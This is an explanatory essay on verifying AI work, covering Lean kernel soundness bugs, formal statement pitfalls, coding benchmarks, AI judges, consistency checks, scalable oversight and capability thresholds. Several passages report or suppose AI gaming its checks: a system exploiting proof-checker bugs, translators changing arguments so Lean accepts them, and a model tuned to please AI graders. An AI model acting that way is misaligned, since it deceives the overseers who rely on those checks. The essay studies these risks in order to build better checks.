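In July 2026 the kernel accepted a false proof. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so anyone could have used the same bug to "prove" any statement, including the Riemann hypothesis.

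*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), traces the problem to certain nested definitions, where the kernel dropped one component before checking it. The developers had a fix ready within an hour of Gopinathan's report. However, Kumar's file had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker. Nanoda did check the dropped component, but that version had an unrelated bug that happened to let through exactly what the false proof needed. An up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

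Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, took the episode as evidence against relying on second checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) writes that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in security to look for more kernel bugs, and nanoda caught every one he found. These cases came from a deliberate search for bugs, so Paulson may still be right about proofs that people put forward in earnest.

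Two checkers protect well against accidents, since the same error would have to get past both. They protect less well against someone who deliberately searches for a loophole in each that can be exploited together. AI systems are good at such searches, and some people began to worry that a system told to prove a hard theorem would find it easier to exploit a bug. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, considers this worry theoretical so far, as he has not seen an AI agent try it without being asked. Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated system could almost certainly succeed, though he saw no sign of such an exploit in the Riemann proof.

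Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, wanted a checker that came with a proof of its own soundness. At the end of July, he asked Claude to build one that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. That version was too slow, but it led to con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a *model* in set theory, meaning that every object in the accepted mathematics can be interpreted as a set so that all the accepted theorems are true. A contradiction can't be true in any model, so con-leche can't accept one, provided that set theory itself is consistent.

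Some trust is still necessary. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and bugs in that kernel prompted the whole effort. The risk is limited because a kernel bug would matter only if the proof happened to depend on it, and people can run other checkers on the same proof. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also have a bug, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, as con-ron, together with a proof that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. De Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the same compiler bug is very unlikely to exist in both languages.

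On the day of the Riemann proof, the copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean stopped without accepting or rejecting the proof, because they didn't support one kind of definition in Alpöge's code. A newer version of con-leche supported it and accepted the proof, and con-ron had also accepted the proof by the next day.

### The lines that people have to read

None of these programs can establish that the theorem is the one mathematicians care about. For that, somebody has to read the statement. Translated from Lean, Mathlib's version reads as follows for every complex number $s$:

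$$\text{if } \zeta(s) = 0, \quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\} \quad \text{and} \quad s \neq 1, \quad \text{then } \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here $\zeta$ is the Riemann zeta function and $\operatorname{Re}(s)$ is the real part of $s$. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes each condition in turn. The function is zero at every negative even number, so the statement would be false without the condition excluding them, with $s = -2$ as a counterexample.

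The odder condition, $s \neq 1$, concerns a point where the zeta function is mathematically undefined. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's definition assigns one there, about −0.977. David Loeffler left this condition out of the formal statement he first announced, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the danger. If the artificial value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. The value isn't 0, and a proof in Lean shows that the statement means the same with or without the condition.

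Alpöge's release also proves versions for a wider family, the Dirichlet L-functions, and he supplied those statements himself. Two of them apply only where the real part of $s$ is strictly greater than 0, and both would be false with "greater than or equal to". In total, a person who wants to rely on the release has about twenty lines to read, but reading them properly takes some knowledge of both Lean and number theory.

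A short statement can also go wrong. Xena shows a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that looks right but lets the numbers be 0. Since $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, the statement is false. This error is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. A slip that makes the theorem true but easier is worse. For instance, if the statement accidentally required the first two numbers to be equal, it would mean only that no fraction is the cube root of 2, or the fourth root, and so on. An AI system could prove that in a few lines, and every checker would rightly accept the proof.

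Some theorems have statements that are too long to read quickly. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The definitions that the theorem's statement needs take up about 5,600 lines of code, most of them in a library that AI wrote. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He considered the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement was right, presumably because a faulty definition would probably have made the theorem false. That is reasonable evidence, but a faulty definition could instead have made the theorem easier to prove. A person's ability to judge a formal proof therefore depends much more on the length of the statement than on the length of the proof.

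### True for reasons that nobody can explain

The certificate establishes that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Mathematicians have published many theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then...", and they can now drop the condition without reading Alpöge's code.

They can't yet say why it is true. Aaronson expects them to be satisfied only when they can explain and rebuild the ideas themselves, which he thinks will take years. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein reports that all six checkers supplied with Lean accepted it. The shorter proof is much easier to recheck, and perhaps to study, but Rubinstein's explanatory guide still rests on thirteen unproved steps.

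A certificate also doesn't cover an explanation written to go with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with the accompanying Lean proof and found that the two don't correspond. An AI system that translates a written argument into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, so it can succeed by changing the argument. The theorem is still true if the Lean statement expresses it correctly, but a mathematician who studies the written version may be learning an argument that no program has checked.

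On the day Alpöge released his code, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. A human had written this one for human readers. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. They could argue about particular pages of the draft, which hardly anybody could do with Alpöge's code, but they had no program that could confirm the whole proof.

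### Retractions with and without Lean

Aaronson observed that, as of 20 November, nobody had needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, while people had retracted several that came without one. He gave this as a reason to bet on the Riemann proof.

Early evidence suggests that mathematics papers with Lean code are more reliable, but there is little of it. OpenAI's October release contained 722 mathematics papers, roughly 300 of them with Lean code. Three of the other 400 or so were later retracted because of a sign error, while none of those with Lean code were. If papers with Lean code were just as prone to retraction, we would expect about two retractions among them, and there would be none by chance about one time in ten. The three retractions are also weaker evidence than three unrelated failures would be, because the papers had the same kind of error. The way the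 checkers work is a better reason to trust certified results.

Lean code published with a paper doesn't always verify the paper's main theorem. Xena reports that in about 38 cases from the October release, the code doesn't even state that theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed the code proved more, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it verified the main result.

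### Code that passes its tests

Software rarely has a specification as short and complete as a theorem. A team usually tests some of what it wants and leaves the rest to a *maintainer*, a person who decides which changes a project accepts. A maintainer might reject a change that passes every test because it duplicates an existing function or makes the program hard to extend.

*SWE-Gate* (Li, 2026) measured this gap using 303 repair tasks from 75 open-source projects, built around requirements taken from real reviewers' comments on proposed changes. AI agents running on four models produced 644 repairs that passed the ordinary tests. Of these, 221 (34 percent) broke the reviewers' requirements, even though the tasks included them.

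The benchmark has a second set of tests for those requirements, so a program could catch problems that the ordinary tests had missed. Part of the gap between passing tests and acceptable code therefore comes from missing tests, but a reviewer had to notice and describe each problem before a test for it could be written.

Other standards are harder to turn into tests. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, had experienced maintainers write detailed criteria for code they would accept. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in late October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 45.5 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8 percent. These figures are weighted averages over the criteria, not the share of changes that a maintainer would accept, and a solution that fails an essential criterion gets zero. Cognition deliberately made this version harder than the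 last, on which Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6 percent, so the lower score doesn't show whether the model has got worse.

Maintainers miss problems too. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 accepted changes written by AI agents and 5,044 human changes to the same projects in the same period. The odds that an accepted change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. If 10 in 100 human changes needed a fix, about 15 in 100 agent changes would. The agents may have been given different kinds of task, so the comparison doesn't show that they write worse code than people would for the same task. About 70 percent of the confirmed fixes to agents' changes came from the same agent that wrote the change.

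A maintainer's decision is an imperfect measure of quality. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 agent-proposed changes and found that some rejections may reflect a project's workflow, or reasons the reviewer never wrote down, rather than bad code. Acceptance can also overstate the quality of an agent's work, since 15.4 percent of the accepted changes had needed explicit help from a reviewer.

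Code changes written by AI agents have improved quickly. Miguel de Icaza, who has maintained SwiftTerm, a software library for text terminals, for seven years, estimates that about 80 percent of the changes people now send him involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he writes that early attempts patched over symptoms and weren't worth accepting, but that over the past year the changes have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right. This is one maintainer's experience with one project, but he knows its code well enough to judge the changes.

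Tests can also be wrong. A test might require a particular error message that the task never mentioned, and so reject working code. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, then a standard benchmark of software repairs, because some tests were flawed and models had seen some of the material in training. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken. A practitioner who relies on test results needs someone to have checked the tests, just as a mathematician who relies on Lean needs someone to have read the statement being proved.

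### Tasks without a test

Nobody can write such a test for a good essay. A program can count words and find spelling mistakes, and a person can look up quotations and dates. An essay can pass all these checks and still be dull or unconvincing, and two competent readers may disagree about whether it is. Huyen asks how anyone would define "good" here but doesn't offer a definition.

Companies choose AI applications whose results they can measure. Huyen notes that the most common business uses of AI have clear criteria, such as catching fraud, writing code and recommending products. She compares this to searching for a lost key under a lamppost because the light is better there. Some valuable uses may go untried because nobody knows how to score them.

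Even when an AI application's results can be measured, something else may have caused them. If a shop's sales rise after it installs a system that recommends products, the cause may be a promotion that ran in the same month. To find out, the shop needs to show recommendations to a randomly chosen group of customers and not to the rest, then compare sales between the two groups.

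## Judging without an answer key

Evaluators have no answer key when they judge the quality of an essay, or when they judge a forecast for 2035 before that year arrives. They can still pick the better of two answers, look for contradictions among a system's answers, or have another AI system search for mistakes.

### Choosing the better of two

In *comparative evaluation*, an evaluator reads two outputs side by side and picks the better one. Huyen dates its use for ranking AI models to 2021, when Anthropic adopted it. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks models by its visitors' votes, and ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and asks which they prefer.

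A common way to turn such votes into a ranking is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives each system a single strength $s$. The chance that people prefer system A to system B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If the strengths are equal, A has a 50 percent chance of winning. If A's strength is 1 higher, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, so A's chance is 1/1.37, or 73 percent. If A's strength is 2 higher, the chance is 88 percent.

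A program estimates the strengths from the votes. Suppose A wins 73 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 73 of 100 against C. Strengths of 1, 0 and −1 fit these results and imply that A would beat C 88 percent of the time, although nobody has compared the two. A leaderboard can therefore rank many models without showing voters every pair.

The formula assumes that one number is enough to describe a system. If voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by 73 votes to 27, no set of strengths fits the votes. The program would rate all three systems equal and wrongly predict a tie between every pair.

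A strength also doesn't measure how good a system is in absolute terms. If two summaries of a report are both wrong, one of them still wins the vote. A ranking has no maximum score, though, so it can't become saturated as long as stronger models keep arriving, as Huyen points out.

Comparison may work even when the answers are better than anything the evaluator could have written. Huyen cites Meta's 2023 paper on its Llama 2 model, which reported that people could still give useful feedback on pairs of answers when the writing was beyond the ability of the best human annotators. But writing is a favourable case, because a reader can tell which of two paragraphs she finds clearer by reading them. To choose between two business plans, she would have to predict which would make more money.

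Huyen also warns that the answer users prefer may not be correct. Users can't settle by voting whether mobile phone radiation causes brain tumours. Suppose system A answers 90 percent of medical questions correctly but writes badly, while system B answers 70 percent correctly and writes well. If voters can't judge the medicine and choose the better-written answer 73 percent of the time, B ends up one unit ahead of A. As with a faulty answer key, collecting more data would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Developers also use such votes to train models, so the voters' mistakes can end up in the next model.

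### Catching contradictions

Suppose an AI system gives a 40 percent chance of at least one rainy day next week and a 50 percent chance of at least two. Any week with at least two rainy days also has at least one, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. At least one of the forecasts must be wrong, and a reader can work this out before the week begins, without knowing anything about the weather. But she can't tell which one is wrong, or whether both are.

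*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this idea into a general method. An evaluator finds a set of questions with a known relation $P$, which implies that their true answers have some relation $Q$. She then checks whether the system's answers also have relation $Q$.

In the rain example, $P$ is the fact that the second event can't happen without the first. $Q$ is the rule that the second event can't be more probable than the first, and a single violation of this rule proves a mistake.

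They first tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. It rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who is winning. Yet doing so changed Leela's rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2 percent of 200,000 such positions, and by more than 0.5 in only 0.09 percent, or about 180. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at zero.

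A novice can see that these ratings conflict, even though no grandmaster could have supplied the right ones. But random checks will find few such failures in a strong system. Letting Leela search eight times as many moves made failures 3 to 6.6 times rarer. A program that looked for troublesome positions found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling did.

Fluri and colleagues then asked two OpenAI models of the time for forecasts and applied four checks. For each check, they scored the size of a contradiction from 0 to 1 and counted anything above 0.2 as strong.

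| Check | What has to hold | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong contradictions (%) | GPT-4, strong contradictions (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Negation | The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100 percent | 52.6 | 10.9 |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8 | 12.5 |
| Change over time | A forecast for the 100-metre world record never gets slower in later years | 42.0 | 16.0 |
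| Bayes' rule | Two ways of calculating the chance that both events happen agree | 68.6 | 58.8 |

The last check uses the equation $P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$, since each side is the chance that A and B both happen. Suppose a system gives A a 50 percent chance and B a 20 percent chance. It also gives B a 30 percent chance if A happens, and A a 40 percent chance if B happens. The chance of both is then 15 percent (0.5 × 0.3) if calculated from the chance of A, but 8 percent (0.2 × 0.4) if calculated from the chance of B. Few people would notice this inconsistency by reading the four forecasts, but a spreadsheet calculation would reveal it immediately.

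Reducing one kind of contradiction didn't reduce the others. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering, its rate of strong negation failures fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but its paraphrase failures rose slightly and its Bayes' rule failures didn't fall.

The method also works where people disagree about the right answer. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the criminal records of 1,560 real suspects and asked whether each should get bail. In 78 cases, it refused bail but would have granted it if the same person's record had been worse. Two judges with opposite views on bail could still agree that these decisions are inconsistent.

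Those models are long obsolete. More recently, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models to predict scientific results, using original questions and versions with the claim reversed. On results published after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 answered 49.1 percent of the yes-or-no questions correctly, about the same as guessing. It did much better at choosing which of several methods would lead to an advance, scoring 79.2 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

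One of their examples shows how a system can pass a consistency check and still be wrong. GPT-5.4 wrongly predicted that no study by December 2025 would find that a certain kind of compound strengthened the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening side effects. When asked the reversed question, it gave a consistent answer that was also wrong, predicting a study in which such compounds did not strengthen the pain relief.

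A system can easily be consistent and still be wrong. For example, a weather program that gives every kind of rain a zero chance would never contradict itself. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that finding no contradictions doesn't show that a system has no faults. No complete list of checks exists, and a developer could train a system to pass the well-known ones.

The supermarket analyst could try this on her discount estimate by asking for the effect in June, in July, and over both months together. If the answers were 2, 3 and 6 percent, at least one would have to be wrong, because the combined effect must lie between the monthly ones. She would learn much less from answers of 5, 7 and 6 percent, because all three could be wrong for the same reason, for example if the stores without a discount were in colder towns.

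### AI systems as judges

An *AI judge* is an AI system that scores the work of AI systems or chooses between two examples of it. Many companies already rely on one because it can read a book and grade a summary in seconds. Huyen reports that AI judges did 58 percent of the evaluations on LangChain's popular platform in 2023. That year, Zheng and colleagues found in an experiment that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences 85 percent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. This shows that GPT-4 had learned what people prefer, but as with the medical answers, what people prefer may not be correct.

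AI judges also have biases. In Zheng's experiment, GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10 percent higher win rate, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25 percent higher win rate. Judges often prefer whichever answer they read first. Wu and Aji found in 2023 that GPT-4 and Claude-1 preferred answers of about 100 words with factual errors to correct answers of about 50 words. Length bias seems to have decreased as models improved, since GPT-4 was less prone to it than GPT-3.5.

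*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) found that swapping the order of two research proposals changed some models' preferences by up to 25 percentage points. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average the results. If a judge gives proposal A a 70 percent chance of being better when it comes first and 45 percent when it comes second, the average is 57.5 percent. Averaging removes the effect of order, but in this example it leaves only a slight preference for A. In this study, the models whose preferences shifted most were also less accurate, even after averaging.

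A team may also change its judge without realising that this affects the scores. Huyen gives the example of an application whose coherence score rises from 90 to 92 percent in a month. The application may have improved, or a colleague may have made the judge more lenient by correcting a typo in its instructions.

Systems can also learn to please a judge. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, but any team that uses AI judges to train a system and then to test it faces this risk.

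Many teams use their strongest model to grade the weaker ones. But as Huyen points out, the strongest model then has no stronger judge, and the team needs some other way to find out which model is strongest. A model that grades itself will probably be too generous. A weaker model can judge a stronger one only if judging an answer is easier than producing one, which depends on the task.

### Judges with the same blind spots

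Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, repeat the standard advice that a model shouldn't judge itself or another model from its family. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that this isn't enough, because models from different companies can make similar mistakes.

Their measure of similarity works like Cohen's kappa, comparing how often two models give the same answer with how often they would do so by chance. Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of four-option questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right 81 percent of the time and both wrong 1 percent of the time. When both are wrong, they choose the same wrong option a third of the time, so they agree on about 81.3 percent of the questions. If they actually agree on 90 percent,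 their similarity is

$$\frac{0.90 - 0.813}{1 - 0.813} \approx 0.46$$

A score of 0 would mean that the models agree no more than unrelated models with the same accuracy, and 1 would mean that they always agree. The full measure also accounts for how confident each model was in each option.

The researchers had nine AI judges mark answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. The models also answered multiple-choice versions of the questions, which gave the researchers a separate measure of accuracy. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and 67 percent of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice versions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent, so the judge ranked the two models in the wrong order.

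All the judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves (the average correlation was 0.84). Part of the reason is that good models resemble each other. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge. An obvious explanation is that a judge with a false belief will mark it as correct in another model's answer. The study can't prove that similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to its judge without also making it less able.

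Similarity also weakens panels of judges. If each of two judges misses 10 percent of errors, together they would miss only 1 percent if their blind spots were unrelated, but still 10 percent if their blind spots were the same. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Those models are now old, but if the trend has continued, adding a second strong judge provides less protection than it used to.

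### Pointing to a single mistake

Most AI judges grade a whole answer. In the testing protocol that Marro and colleagues designed for the post-comprehension regime, one model instead has to point to a specific mistake in another's answer, and the judges only decide whether it really is a mistake. The protocol works as follows:

1. One model, the *benchmarker*, writes a question and its own answer to it.
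2. The other models try to find fault with them. They may argue that the answer is wrong, that the question is ambiguous or has missing information, or that the answer leaves out too much for anyone to check. If one such criticism succeeds, the question drops out.
3. Another model, the *answerer*, tries the question. If it gives up, it loses the round.
4. The benchmarker either accepts the answer, which means that the answerer wins, or criticises it and supplies a witness of error.
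5. The two models can debate the criticism for up to five turns each.
6. The remaining models vote on the criticism. A unanimous vote is final, and otherwise a person decides.
7. A program calculates a ranking from all the wins and losses.

The second step keeps a benchmarker from winning with impossible questions, since it has to produce an answer that survives criticism too.

In one round, the question was about operators, which generalise matrices. The answerer gave a formula for the size of an operator and called it the trace norm, but it was the formula for the Hilbert–Schmidt norm. For an operator with eigenvalues 3 and 4, the Hilbert–Schmidt norm is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, while the trace norm is $3 + 4 = 7$. A person can confirm this mistake by looking up the two definitions, without assessing the rest of the answer. The answerer admitted the error in the debate, and every judge except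 GPT-3.5 upheld the criticism. GPT-3.5 reasoned, oddly, that the answerer had dealt with the mistakes by conceding them. Because the vote wasn't unanimous, the case went to a person.

For the ranking, Marro and colleagues use a version of the Bradley–Terry formula in which an answerer competes against a question:

$$\Pr(\text{answerer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta - \alpha - \delta)}}$$

Here $\beta$ is the answerer's strength, $\alpha$ is the benchmarker's strength, and $\delta$ is how much harder this question is than the benchmarker's usual ones. An answerer of strength 2 has a 73 percent chance of success on a typical question from a benchmarker of strength 1. If $\delta$ is 1, the chance falls to 50 percent. The program estimates each question's difficulty from the results, so nobody has to label questions as easy or hard.

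A benchmarker's strength combines its skill at writing hard questions with its skill at finding mistakes. The researchers considered separating the two skills but couldn't. When an answer survives, the result is the same whether the question was easy or the benchmarker missed an error.

### Eight models and 352 questions

Marro and colleagues tried the protocol on eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model had up to five attempts to write a valid question in each of 44 areas of mathematics. This allowed for up to 352 questions and, with seven other models to answer each one, 2,464 rounds. The four strongest models succeeded in all 44 areas, while GPT-3.5 succeeded in only eight.

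After filtering, 1,897 rounds remained. The answerers gave an answer in 1,819 of them. The benchmarkers accepted 1,201 of those answers and criticised the rest. The judges voted unanimously to uphold 566 criticisms and to reject ten, and people had to settle only 44. These people all had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science, and they could use any tool, including AI. Their work took about 90 hours.

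The resulting strengths predicted the outcomes of held-back rounds with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent for always predicting the more common outcome. The ranking also broadly matched the models' results on three mathematics competitions (rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85). This is an undemanding test, since the weakest models scored below 20 percent in the competitions and the strongest mostly above 90, so almost any sensible method would tell them apart. The four strongest models, which a practitioner would most want to compare, came out close together.

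The researchers wanted to know whether people could still settle these disputes once AI systems were far ahead of them. They couldn't test that directly, so they used weak models in place of people. GPT-3.5 answered only 15.7 percent of the questions correctly, according to GPT-5.4, a much stronger model whose judgments they treated as correct. Surprisingly, GPT-5.4 still agreed with GPT-3.5's verdicts on criticisms 95.3 percent of the time. The final ranking hardly changed when any of the eight models replaced the human adjudicators.

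This is encouraging, but high agreement was easy to achieve. The judges settled 576 criticisms unanimously and upheld 566 of them, so a judge that upheld everything would have matched them 98 percent of the time. The eight models' agreement with GPT-5.4 ranged from 88 to 96 percent, which puts GPT-3.5 near the top even though it was by far the worst at mathematics. Perhaps checking these criticisms took almost no mathematical skill, or perhaps nearly all of them were plainly right. A better test would include many convincing but false criticisms, because a weak judge could mistakenly uphold them.

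### Answers that survive

An answer that survives the protocol may still be wrong. To see how often this happened, Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4 look for contradictions between pairs of surviving answers to the same question. It found them in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or 4.2 percent. At least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong, although nobody had proved either one wrong.

When GPT-3.5 wrote one of the answers, the rate was between 14.5 and 18.3 percent. For pairs from the four strongest models, it was at most 0.4 percent. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that the protocol lets fewer errors through as models improve. It probably does, but contradictions can reveal only errors that the models don't share. If strong models increasingly make the same mistakes, as Goel and colleagues found, two wrong answers would agree and pass the check. The critic and the whole panel could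 also miss the same mistake.

Some wrong answers cannot be shown to be wrong with a short proof. For example, a system might assert that an object exists without showing how to construct it. If the object doesn't exist, proving that could take a longer argument than the answer itself. Marro and colleagues say their method is unsuited to this kind of claim.

Developers have similar reservations about their own tests. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety testing, OpenAI added a note explaining that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

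### Help for weaker judges

Researchers call this wider problem *scalable oversight*, which means supervising AI systems that may be better at the task than their supervisors. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) describes an early experiment in which people worked with a capable AI system. In Huyen's account, they probed it for consistency, looked at several of its answers to the same question, and combined these using their own judgement. They still had to answer the whole question, whereas the people in Marro's protocol only had to decide whether one alleged mistake was real.

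Another proposal is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue and a weaker judge picks the winner. Proponents hope each side will expose the other's errors, so that the judge doesn't have to find them alone. Marro and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras that, for a broad class of problems, a judge with limited computing power can settle disputes between much more powerful debaters, even if it couldn't solve the problem itself. The proof assumes idealised debaters, so it doesn't establish that a tired person will be able to follow a real debate.

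Marro's experiment shows that weak models can reach much the same verdicts as people when they have a specific criticism and a debate to read. It doesn't show how much the debate helped, since the researchers didn't compare these judges with others that saw only the criticism. In the operator example, the debate misled GPT-3.5, which treated the answerer's confession as a defence.

Baig and colleagues studied debate between people by asking AI safety researchers to score research proposals alone, then discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. To see whether the discussions helped, they measured how often a researcher's preferences matched those of others who hadn't been in the same discussion.

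| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion (%) | Agreement after discussion (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weak | 56 | 46 |
| Medium | 49 | 42 |
| Strong | 59 | 68 |
| All | 53 | 49 |

The researchers' initial preferences agreed about half the time, as they would if chosen at random. Discussion by itself didn't help. Agreement was clearly better than chance only for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after a discussion, and these were fewer than a fifth of the total. The discussions did show why people disagreed. In 17 percent of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. The disagreements that talking can't settle include the 23 percent of cases in which they expected different results from an experiment.

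### Judging research proposals

A research proposal rarely contains an obvious error, so evaluators usually have to judge whether the work would succeed and whether it would matter if it did. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had AI agents write more than 90,000 proposals from the research literature up to 2025 and compared them with human papers published in 2026. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. An evaluator who judged by presentation would therefore have missed most of the difference. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI agents, because the published papers described work that had already been done.

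Even experts' expectations are uncertain. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) notes that judgements of ideas often flip once someone has tried them. Its benchmark uses points in long tasks where an AI agent had to choose a direction, and treats the choice that led to the better recorded outcome as the better one. This method replaces opinion with results, but someone has to do the work first, which can take months for a safety project.

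Baig and colleagues therefore used experts' preferences. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. They built a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals from these scores. In each pair, one researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident in both scores after discussion. An AI model has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

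The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose correctly 60 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimated that experienced researchers would manage 77 percent, based on how often other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal. Guessing would usually score between 40 and 60 percent on so few pairs, so Fable 5 was only just better than chance, and none of the other models was clearly better than chance. The 77 percent estimate is also uncertain, and it applies only to pairs that the researchers had chosen because one proposal seemed clearly better.

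One cause of the models' errors was that they gave too much weight to the AI safety question each proposal answered. They saw the same instructions as the human researchers, which said not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same one. Fable 5 also improved from 48 to 60 percent when it had more time to reason.

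A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and that the models used little text for reasoning and couldn't search the web. The paper's schedule supports the ten-minute estimate, with 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion for every 15 proposals. People who assess real funding applications would usually take longer, and might agree more.

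The benchmark measures agreement with researchers, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose points whenever they were wrong. The bank's fraud software lost points in the same way when it caught something the analysts had missed. A low score could therefore come from better judgement, but that is unlikely here because the models' answers were sensitive to the order of the proposals.

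## How AI developers decide that a capability threshold has been reached

A researcher can set aside a proposal they can't judge, but a company that has just trained a new AI model has to decide whether to release it and with what protections. That decision depends on what the model can do. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which the developer's own rules, or someone else's, require a change.

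Pillay (2024), in *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all voluntarily committed to hold back models, or to take steps against possible harm, if tests revealed particularly worrying abilities. The companies set out these commitments in documents called *safety frameworks*.

### From a threshold to a decision

The frameworks differ in detail but follow much the same procedure. The developer writes down a threshold and the protections it will add when a model reaches it. One such threshold is that a model could substantially help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The developer then chooses tests and runs them on each new model, and someone decides whether the model is below the threshold.

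The final decision takes judgement because the tests only approximate the threshold. Developers won't have a student try to build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, so they test knowledge and planning instead.

Testers can show that a model has an ability with one convincing success. If it breaks into a well-defended server, it can break into well-defended servers. To rule an ability out, they need a longer argument:

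1. Any model with the ability would pass this test.
2. The testers gave this model a fair chance to pass.
3. The model failed.
4. So the model doesn't have the ability.

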